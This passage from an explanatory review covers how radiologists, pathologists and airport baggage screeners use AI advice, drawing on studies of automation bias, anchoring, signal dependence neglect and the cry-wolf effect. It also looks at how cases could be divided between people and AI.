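Over the whole test set, the AI that these readers used had a sensitivity of 65% (26 of 40 cancers) and a specificity of 30% (6 of 20 healthy women). The real product performs far better than this; the figures are low because the researchers chose so many cases that it got wrong. An earlier study by the same Nottingham group, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, found that a commercial AI did about as well as human readers on test sets that the NHS uses to check its staff.

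Results look much better when researchers do not choose cases based on the AI's errors. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 screening examinations with and without an AI. Half of the examinations were cancer cases. With the AI, the chance that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case (the area under the curve, or AUC) rose from 93% to 97%. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could be due to chance.

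Eye tracking in that experiment showed that the radiologists looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds with the AI and 4.4 seconds without it. The share of the breast that they looked at closely fell from 11.1% without the AI to 9.5% with it, and total reading time barely changed. Gommers told the radiology society RSNA, for *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, that radiologists seemed to take a second look when scores were high and to be reassured when they were low. This habit helps when the AI has marked the right place, but it draws attention away from the cancer when the AI has missed it.

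The two results are compatible because the average depends on how often the AI is right. In the example of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer and the AI misses six. If readers' sensitivity on those six falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Nottingham, they miss about two more cancers. They offset that loss if the AI's marks raise their sensitivity on the other 54 by about 4 points. In the Nottingham test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, the marks would have had to raise sensitivity on the other 26 by 17 points to offset the loss. Readers who are helped and misled to the same degree in both settings could therefore find more cancers with the AI than without it in a hospital, but fewer in an experiment. The Nottingham result does not contradict a Swedish trial in which AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% at unchanged specificity, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography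 finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

A week after the Nottingham paper, McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) published in *Radiology* a far larger study of AI in routine work. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* compared 577,742 American screening mammograms from before and after five groups of practices adopted a new AI system. General radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after it. Specialists in breast imaging found 4.76 per 1,000 with the same system, not significantly more than without it. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.40%. They made about eleven extra recalls for each extra cancer found, which is fewer recalls per cancer than before the change.

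It is unclear how much of this improvement came from radiologists using the AI's advice well. The system marked suspicious areas, but it also sent an examination to a breast specialist for review if the AI rated it suspicious and the radiologist had not recalled the patient. The specialists may therefore have found some of the extra cancers. Other changes in the practices or their patients could also have affected the before-and-after comparison, although the researchers adjusted for several of these. The company that sells the system ran the study. More importantly for over-reliance, Hall (2026) notes in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the researchers had no data on cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. The study therefore would not have detected whether radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI missed.

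In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane compares the two *Radiology* papers and concludes that they differ because of the human reader. Specialist training may well matter, since the American specialists gained little from the AI. Years of experience do not explain that result, because the specialists had a median of 11 years and the general radiologists 19, according to Hall. But the mix of cases could produce a difference in this direction even if the readers were identical, and the second check by specialists would add to it.

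### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a task with numerical answers, which, unlike yes-or-no decisions, can show how far advice shifts the judgment of someone who does not fully accept it. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone and, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's errors were real rather than planted. The researchers trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and also used it on images from two others, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the 20.

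On average, the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentage, from 13.6 to 11.7 points away without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. By that standard, the experts switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times. These 38 cases, out of 560 assisted estimates, give the study's automation bias rate of 7%.

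The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth, but among the switches that followed its advice, harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones. This can happen because correcting an estimate from 80% to 60% is a large improvement that does not cross a decision threshold, while a small error, such as moving from 27% to 23%, can change which test a laboratory runs. Reporting only one of these measures would have been misleading about the AI's value.

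The 7% is harmful switches as a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the mammogram results. It may also include changes that the AI did not cause. Experts who look at the same image two weeks apart sometimes give different answers even without AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, which is giving too much weight to information because it came first or stands out. In their statistical model of the final estimate, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. More experienced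 experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

Not all of this is bias, because someone who gets advice from an independent source about as accurate as she is should move her estimate roughly halfway towards it, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, although they moved less, and this is better evidence of a problem.

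Even that pull is difficult to measure, because the AI and the expert are both estimating the same true percentage. The AI's figure would partly predict the expert's second estimate even if she ignored it. The study's other measure of reliance, a version of the weight of advice, doesn't distinguish between moving toward the AI's figure and moving away from it. An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 40% and then says 20% scores 0.33 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice, although she has moved away from it. The effect of the countdown is more convincing, because it is a difference between two conditions that share these flaws.

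### From an enriched test set to ordinary work

Changing the mix of cases in an experiment changes how people read them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 old mammograms, half from women with cancer, and looked up what the original readers had decided during routine screening in Stockholm. Three other radiologists read them as a test set, first without an AI and at least six weeks later with one. Two radiologists read each case and discussed any that either had flagged. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts using the signal detection formulas given earlier.

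| Who judged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d*′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readers, routine screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Without the AI, the study radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, whereas the original readers had recalled 2% of them. The researchers think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the study and, without meaning to, began to recall women on less evidence. They were also worse than the original readers at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it, perhaps because they lacked the patient information that the original readers had. The AI moved them towards its balance of sensitivity and specificity. Its threshold came from an earlier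 study, in which researchers had set it to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

In the Nottingham test set, the AI lowered readers' sensitivity by six points, from 81%. Their sensitivity started that high because two-thirds of the women in the set had cancer, which made readers recall more readily than they would at work and gave them more correct recalls to lose. In routine screening, the original readers found 61% of the cancers, while the AI alone flagged 69%, so the same pull towards the AI's judgements might have raised their sensitivity. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this pull, which a screening programme could use to make its readers more consistent, from over-reliance on wrong advice. The Nottingham results may reflect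 both.

The frequency of AI errors also affects how accurate radiologists are overall. If the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues kept the same accuracy under right and wrong advice, they would grade 71% of mammograms correctly when 30% of suggestions are wrong, and 80% when 5% are, but their accuracy might change with the error rate. A critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice, because the advice was simulated and so much of it was wrong. A similar share of the advice was altered in a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, where radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases.

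People who see that many errors may become suspicious. If so, the experiments understate how often a reader would follow a rare error from an AI she has trusted for years. Paola Clauser, whose editorial on the Nottingham study is quoted by Hall, similarly worries that radiologists used to a good AI might not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse.

Enriched test sets are therefore useful for showing that wrong advice can change expert decisions, and for comparing groups of readers or designs on the same cases. They cannot show how many cancers a hospital will miss, because that also depends on how often the AI errs there, how many of those cancers its readers would have found alone, and how far they follow the AI when both cancers and errors are rare. Using AI to sort cases would still leave cancer much rarer in ordinary work than in these test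 sets. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that removing half the mammograms from a reader's list would raise prevalence only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Researchers could get better figures by following the hospital experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. They could take cancer cases that a hospital's AI has missed and add them to the hospital's ordinary workload, slowly enough that cancer stays rare. This would take many months, and they would have to remove the added cases before anyone mistook them for real patients.

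## How radiologists combine AI probabilities with their own reading

Many AI tools give a probability instead of a mark or a grade. A radiologist who thinks a disease is unlikely and then sees an AI probability of 60% has to decide how much to revise her own estimate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays.

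The task was diagnosis rather than screening. A doctor had ordered each X-ray for a particular patient, and the two findings in the main analysis were present in about 15% of cases, far more often than cancer is in breast screening. But a mammogram reader who receives a risk score has the same problem as these radiologists. The AI has examined the same image, so its score partly repeats what she already knows.

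### The experiment

The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They used a slider to give the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. For each patient, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI, a 2019 research model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The main results concern airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

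Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three designs, because each way of comparing readings has a weakness.

| Radiologists | Patients each | Comparison | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Different patients with and without AI | Cannot show how the AI changed the reading of one patient |
| 33 | 60 | The same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember earlier readings |
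| 35 | 50 | The same patients, first without AI and then with it | A second look may change the reading by itself |

Memory of earlier sessions does not seem to have mattered much. The 33 radiologists who assessed the same patients more than once moved their estimates towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Many chest findings have no definitive test, such as a biopsy. Five chest specialists at another hospital therefore read every X-ray using the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if their probability estimates averaged above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that standard. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays at Stanford, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to their results, so they probably took the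 task about as seriously as ordinary work.

### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

On its own, the AI had an AUC of 85% and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Ideally combining its probabilities with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 88%.

The radiologists moved their probabilities toward the AI's when they saw them, which cut the average gap from 21 percentage points with only the X-ray to 17. This did not bring them closer to the specialists' verdict. Their average error was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone, and seeing the AI's figures raised it by 0.3, well within the margin of error. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, lowered the error by 0.9 points, a reduction of only 4% but a statistically significant one.

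Seeing the AI's probabilities had almost no effect on the radiologists' accuracy on average, because it helped with some patients and hurt with others. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale. Too few patients had probabilities above 80% to show the effect of high ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the radiologist's assessment without the AI. Seeing the AI's probabilities made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This result is less certain because a radiologist's readings of the same X-ray vary by chance. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability the first time will tend to give a higher one the next time, with or without an AI. If the finding is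 absent, the AI then appears to have made the reading worse. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability is the same each time.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

More information should never make an ideal decision-maker worse on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes, which are easiest to see in terms of odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number called its likelihood ratio.

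Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The AI's figure, taken by itself, also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she multiplies the odds by 4 again, she gets 16:9, a probability of 64%.

That would be correct if the AI's evidence were independent of hers, as a blood test's might be. But the AI has probably responded to the same shadow. If its figure justifies multiplying the odds from her own reading by only 1.5, the right odds are 6 to 9, or 40%. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for treating two readings of one image as independent.

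The other mistake is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. It differs from under-reliance because a radiologist can neglect the AI's evidence and still end up on the same side as the AI. The model of how radiologists update their beliefs has a weight for each source:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's figure) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

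An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap (1.5 in the example). The version that best fitted the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and used the ratio that ignores the overlap. The radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own reading, but an AI figure with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplied their odds by only about 1.4.

With those weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at 41%, almost exactly the right answer. Ignoring the overlap raises her estimate, and giving the AI too little weight lowers it again. If she gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap, her estimate would move towards 64% and become less accurate.

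The two mistakes do not always cancel out. Suppose she puts another patient's chance of disease at 50% and the AI puts it at 30%. Since only 10% of all patients have the disease, 30% looks like evidence for it, and the fitted weights raise her estimate to 59%. But if, among patients she puts at 50%, those with the disease usually get an AI figure well above 30%, then this figure is evidence against disease, and she should have lowered her estimate.

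Automation neglect alone could not have this effect. A reader who gives her own evidence full weight, allows for the overlap and underweights the AI always moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If she changes her decision, an ideal reader would have changed it too. Signal dependence neglect can move her in the wrong direction, which fits what the radiologists did. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although ideal updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's figure pointed in the opposite direction from ideal updating in 22.5% of readings.

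The researchers estimated what an ideal reader would have concluded by training a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's. They then compared three accounts of how the radiologists had updated their probabilities. The account in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own fitted far better than the two in which they allow for it. The researchers also ruled out a simpler explanation, that radiologists adopt whichever probability is higher because they fear lawsuits. That rule could never lower a radiologist's probability, but the radiologists did lower theirs when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

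The evidence for automation neglect is weaker. People mean different things by "70%", so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting each radiologist's probabilities into how often the finding was actually present. The two weights were then nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. Ignoring the overlap was still the best of the three accounts, though all three fitted much worse than before. Some of the apparent neglect may therefore reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The neglect did not come from general distrust of the AI, because only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

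### Assigning cases to the radiologist, the AI or both

If seeing the AI's probability makes some readings worse, a hospital might do better to withhold it in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to simulate a hospital that uses the AI's probability to decide whether each case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the probability. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding.

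In the simulation, the AI decides almost every airspace opacity case alone if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, accuracy matters more relative to radiologists' time, so radiologists take part more often. But they never take part in more than about 51% of cases, and in most of those they work without the AI. The AI decides the rest alone because it is more accurate on them than radiologists are, whether or not they see its probabilities. Its confident predictions are rarely wrong, so a radiologist who overrides them is unlikely to do better.

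These radiologists combined the AI's probabilities with their own reading imperfectly, so few cases go to a radiologist working with the AI. If they had combined the two perfectly, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases when a missed finding costs $10,000, and radiologists with the AI would decide the rest.

An unaided radiologist spends 2.8 minutes on a patient and makes errors as harmful as 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The most accurate assignment would reduce that harm and save $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

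A real hospital would probably save less, because the simulation deals with one finding at a time. An AI may give a patient a very low probability of airspace opacity but an intermediate probability of a broken rib, and then a radiologist has to read the X-ray anyway. Disease would also be more common among the patients left for radiologists, because the AI would take those who were very unlikely to have a finding. The Stockholm radiologists who read an enriched test set recalled women on less evidence than readers in routine screening, and radiologists here could similarly start reporting findings on less evidence.

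A mathematical result suggests that any such division needs testing where it will be used. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine the probabilities of several predictors into one decision. Unless a rule essentially always defers to the same predictor, it will in some situations do worse than the least accurate predictor. A rule can avoid this by letting a predictor settle only the obvious cases, but a case isn't obvious just because the AI is confident, since the AI's rare confident mistakes might be in patients whom a radiologist would have diagnosed correctly. The theorem limits only what can be guaranteed without further knowledge, so a hospital that has measured how the errors of its AI and radiologists overlap can still find a rule that works.

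### The proposal to separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have drawn on its findings to propose that radiologists and AI mostly do different things instead of examining the same image together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their editorial in *Radiology*, which sets out three arrangements. In the first, the AI starts, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist reads the image first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both. A trauma centre might let AI go first on overnight X-rays and have doctors go first when it is teaching trainees.

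Agarwal and colleagues simulated an arrangement similar to the division of cases, but they did not test the other two, which divide the tasks within a case. Rajpurkar and Topol consider the question open. They want hospitals to run pilots and publish the results, and they suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use.

Rajpurkar has also proposed a more specific rule, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases in which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its probabilities only when they were unsure. Letting the AI read its confident cases fits the experiment well, at least when it is confident that nothing is wrong. Showing clinicians its probabilities for the other cases is more doubtful, because the AI is unsure about those cases and its uncertain probabilities made radiologists worse on average. They might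 still help a radiologist who is unsure herself, but the overall results do not show that.

Many in medicine want a person involved in every case. In an earlier article in Radiology Today, the radiologist Nina Kottler accepts that AI might take the lead in some work, such as sorting cases by urgency, but says that patients do not want AI to care for them autonomously. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, though it mentions a system with 99.9% sensitivity for chest X-ray screening.

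*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, advises against ruling out disease on a negative AI result alone, which the division of cases would do. If only 1% of patients have a disease, 99% of patients cleared at random would be healthy, so developers can often report that nearly all the patients their AI cleared were healthy even if it is poor at detecting the disease. The review favours using AI as a supervised second reader or to help sort cases. However, only one of its studies was a randomised trial and none measured what happened to patients, so it gives little reason to think that supervision by a radiologist is safer than a well-tested division of cases.

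AI and radiologists can also divide the work only partly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI scores determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but a person still read every one. People and AI did complement each other in a child-protection trial, so the chest X-ray result does not mean that they can never do better together.

### Why some radiologists gain and others lose

An average effect near zero could mean that the AI changes little for anyone, or that it helps some radiologists and harms others. In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues analyzed 140 of the participants across fifteen findings to look for ways to predict who would benefit.

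The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points. The range was much wider when they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal overall, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of this spread is due to chance. After a correction for chance, the half of the radiologists who benefited more had errors 0.47 points smaller with the AI, and the other half had errors 0.36 points larger. Without the AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

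Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than less experienced ones. Both findings can be true because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice. An experienced radiologist who pays less attention to an AI avoids some of its mistakes but also misses some of its help.

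Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between radiologists' unaided skill and their improvement with AI when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same readings to measure both, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.3 points more improvement. That pattern reflected bad luck rather than lack of skill, because a radiologist who does badly by chance will usually do better next time.

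A later analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), partly revives the idea. It used all 227 radiologists and measured skill separately from improvement. Martin counted a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' verdict. Accuracy over the fifteen findings rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others whose confidence matched their own accuracy equally well. Among equally accurate radiologists, the gain was larger for those whose confidence matched their accuracy better.

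That is plausible, because someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to listen to advice. This is a matter of confidence in her own readings rather than trust in the AI, and Patton found that both affect how people use automation. But the differences are small, at 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference between radiologists (one standard deviation). Neither was significant when Martin repeated the analysis on a group of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues studied. A hospital could not yet use such traits to decide who should get the AI.

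The AI's own errors had a clearer effect. Seeing its figure reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points when the figure was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased them by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 readings. Figures that were too high did more harm than figures that were too low by the same amount. In the Nottingham mammogram experiment, by contrast, readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer and better when it marked healthy tissue. The measures may explain part of the difference. Most findings in the chest X-ray data were absent or unlikely, so a low figure from the AI usually brought radiologists closer to the specialists, even if it sometimes led them to miss disease.

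### An old model, an expert standard and little practice

CheXpert dates from 2019. A newer AI would probably be more accurate and less often uncertain, which should reduce the harm, since uncertain predictions caused much of it. But signal dependence neglect is an error in human reasoning, and better software would not automatically correct it. The form of the advice may also matter. Participants saw only probabilities, not which part of the image the AI had responded to. A mark on a shadow that a radiologist had already noticed might have warned her that the AI was relying on the same evidence she was.

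The comparison between the AI and the radiologists depends heavily on the five specialists' judgments, which served as the standard for accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the combined opinion of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists, and its help increased their errors by 0.8 to 1.9 points. When they used the specialists' average probability without converting it to a yes or no, the AI's help reduced errors by 0.6 points. The AI's superiority to most radiologists and the exact average effect of its help are therefore uncertain. The harm from uncertain AI probabilities is better established because it also appeared under the alternative standards.

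Participants also had little practice with this AI. They saw fifty example X-rays with its probabilities and had to answer questions about how it worked, but they never learned whether their readings had been right. Radiologists who use a tool every day may come to treat it differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 lung scans at an American hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

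The change shows that a short experiment may not capture how radiologists use an AI after a year of working with it. It does not show whether they got better at using it, because the agreement rate would look the same whether they had learned that its flags were usually right or had slipped into automation bias. The software's display also improved during the study. Repeat scans cannot show which happened, since only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and treatment can clear a clot in that time.

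After years of use, some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. The software also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over its alerts. Those who hovered over a moderate share, about 26%, agreed with the AI's flags most often, at 91%. Agreement was 81% both among radiologists who hovered over few alerts (8%) and among those who hovered over many (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered often were checking it closely.

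## Simulated baggage and face checks

Airport staff who work with automated advice, like the radiologists, must combine a machine's result for an image with their own judgment. Researchers who simulate this work have less doubt about the right answers, because they know which X-ray images contain a bomb and which pairs of photographs show the same person. For the chest X-rays, the researchers had to rely on five specialists to determine the answers.

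### How screeners resolve explosives alarms

Explosives detection software analyses the X-ray image of a cabin bag and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. Screeners still have to look for guns and knives themselves. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) report in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that modern systems with several X-ray views flag 75% to 90% of bombs and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of other bags.

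Airports handle these alarms in one of two ways. Under on-screen resolution, the screener studies the framed area and either clears the bag or sends it to a second check, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. Under automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes to the second check, whatever the screener thinks of the image.

Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, so airports project stored images of bombs and weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and send staff through security with dummy weapons. This raises the prevalence of targets to about 2–4%.

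### The cry-wolf effect

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), 122 airport screeners worked with simulated detection systems of differing reliability. The alarms helped little with targets that screeners easily found by themselves. Systems with a higher *d*′ (better ability to tell targets from non-targets) helped a lot with harder targets, but screeners followed alarms less often when the PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) was lower. With a false alarm rate of 20% and a PPV of 0.3, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

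People respond less to alarms after many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Screeners learn to discount alarms in this way, as do mammogram readers whose AI flags are mostly false.

At a PPV of 0.3, three of every ten flagged bags contain a bomb and seven are harmless. A screener who can't tell them apart should search all ten if missing a bomb is more than 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as bad as searching a harmless bag. Missing a bomb is obviously far worse than that, so ignoring the alarms doesn't make sense.

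Outside the laboratory, the PPV would be much lower. A system with 90% sensitivity and a 20% false alarm rate reaches a PPV of 0.3 only if about 9% of bags contain a bomb. If 1% of bags contained a real or simulated bomb, the PPV would be about 4%. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be stronger in real baggage screening, unless regular testing keeps screeners alert.

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues shows the harm the effect can do. They hid bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices, which makes the parts of a bomb hard to recognise, and analysed the decisions of 98 screeners in three groups. One group had no detection system and saw the devices in separate trays. The other two had a system that flagged 75% of the bombs, with a false alarm rate of 9%. One of them saw the devices in trays and the other inside packed bags.

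| Screeners with the detection system | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms they ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms they correctly cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs they missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs they found (calculated from the other rows) | about 54% | about 39% |

The system alone flagged 75% of the bombs. Screeners using it found fewer, because they dismissed more of its correct alarms than they caught bombs it had missed. When devices were in trays, screeners with the system still found more bombs than colleagues without it, so there was augmentation but not complementarity, which would require them to outperform the system as well. No group searched packed bags without the system, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped there.

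The screeners acted on true alarms far more often than on false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms blindly. If each alarm is treated as a case to judge, *d*′ is about 1.3 for both groups, but the threshold is 0.46 with trays and 0.75 with bags. These rough figures, calculated from group averages, suggest that screeners who saw packed bags told true alarms from false ones about as well as those who saw trays, but demanded more evidence before acting.

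Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unmarked bombs to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm. This explanation is less certain, because only 4 of the 16 bombs had no alarm, and those four may have been hard to see anyway. Screeners without any system missed more than 46% of all bombs, so missing 60% of the unmarked ones in trays may not be much worse than usual.

Among 59 screeners who filled in a questionnaire, trust in the system did not correlate significantly with following it, either when it raised an alarm or when it raised no alarm. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.20.

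### Alarms in the wrong place

A false explosives alarm can also lead a screener to miss a knife in the same bag. The frame draws attention to a harmless object, and the screener may clear it and stop looking. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* with 112 screeners from one airport. They excluded seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data, leaving 99 for analysis.

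Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 images. The images included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, with at most one of these per bag. The simulated system flagged 48 of the bombs (75%) and raised 32 false alarms (7% of the images without a bomb). The groups differed only in where the false alarms occurred.

| False alarms on harmless bags | False alarms on bags with a gun | False alarms on bags with a knife | Bombs that screeners found |
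|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

Hit rates for knives were about 8 percentage points lower in both groups with misplaced alarms than among screeners whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. The difference was smaller for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. The small differences for bombs could be due to chance.

The average may understate how much false alarms hurt screening of the bags they mark. When all 32 false alarms were misplaced, they marked only half of the bags with knives. If they made no difference to the other half, an 8-point loss overall means a loss of about 16 points on the marked bags.

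The results for the mixed group are harder to explain. It had half as many misplaced alarms as the group whose false alarms were all misplaced, but did no better on knives, and it missed more guns than the group with no misplaced alarms. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners whose false alarms were all misplaced could learn that a wrong frame meant there was a weapon somewhere else. That was true of only half the wrong frames in the mixed group, and it would be true of very few at an airport, where weapons are rare. If this explanation is right, the mixed group is the better guide to real work.

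It is also unclear what the screeners did after seeing a misplaced frame. They spent no less time on these images overall, and nobody tracked their eye movements. Since every group had alarms, the experiment doesn't show whether screeners would find more knives with the system switched off. In the 2022 experiment, no frame appeared on a bag with a gun or a knife, and screeners were no worse at detecting weapons with the system.

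### Searching every alarmed bag

The researchers propose solving both problems by taking the decision about an alarm away from the screener. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested screeners at two international airports with on-screen resolution, automated decision and no system at all. Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms overall, which the researchers judged acceptable for an airport. With on-screen resolution, screeners with less than a year in the job improved considerably. Experienced screeners already recognised complete bombs well and improved only on bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb easier to recognise.

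Based on the figures from the 2022 experiment, a system with a 9% false alarm rate would mark 90 of every 1,000 harmless bags. Screeners who saw devices in trays would send about 12 of those 90 to the second check, so sending every marked bag automatically would add about 78 searches. The share of bombs that reach the second check would rise from about 54% to 85%, if screeners went on finding unmarked bombs at the same rate. With devices in packed bags, it would rise from about 39% to 80%.

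A false alarm rate of 20% would mean 200 searches per 1,000 bags, and some countries have kept on-screen resolution to avoid the queues this would cause. Newer scanners that use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional image may bring the rate below 5%. Huegli and colleagues think airports could then search every alarmed bag without extra staff.

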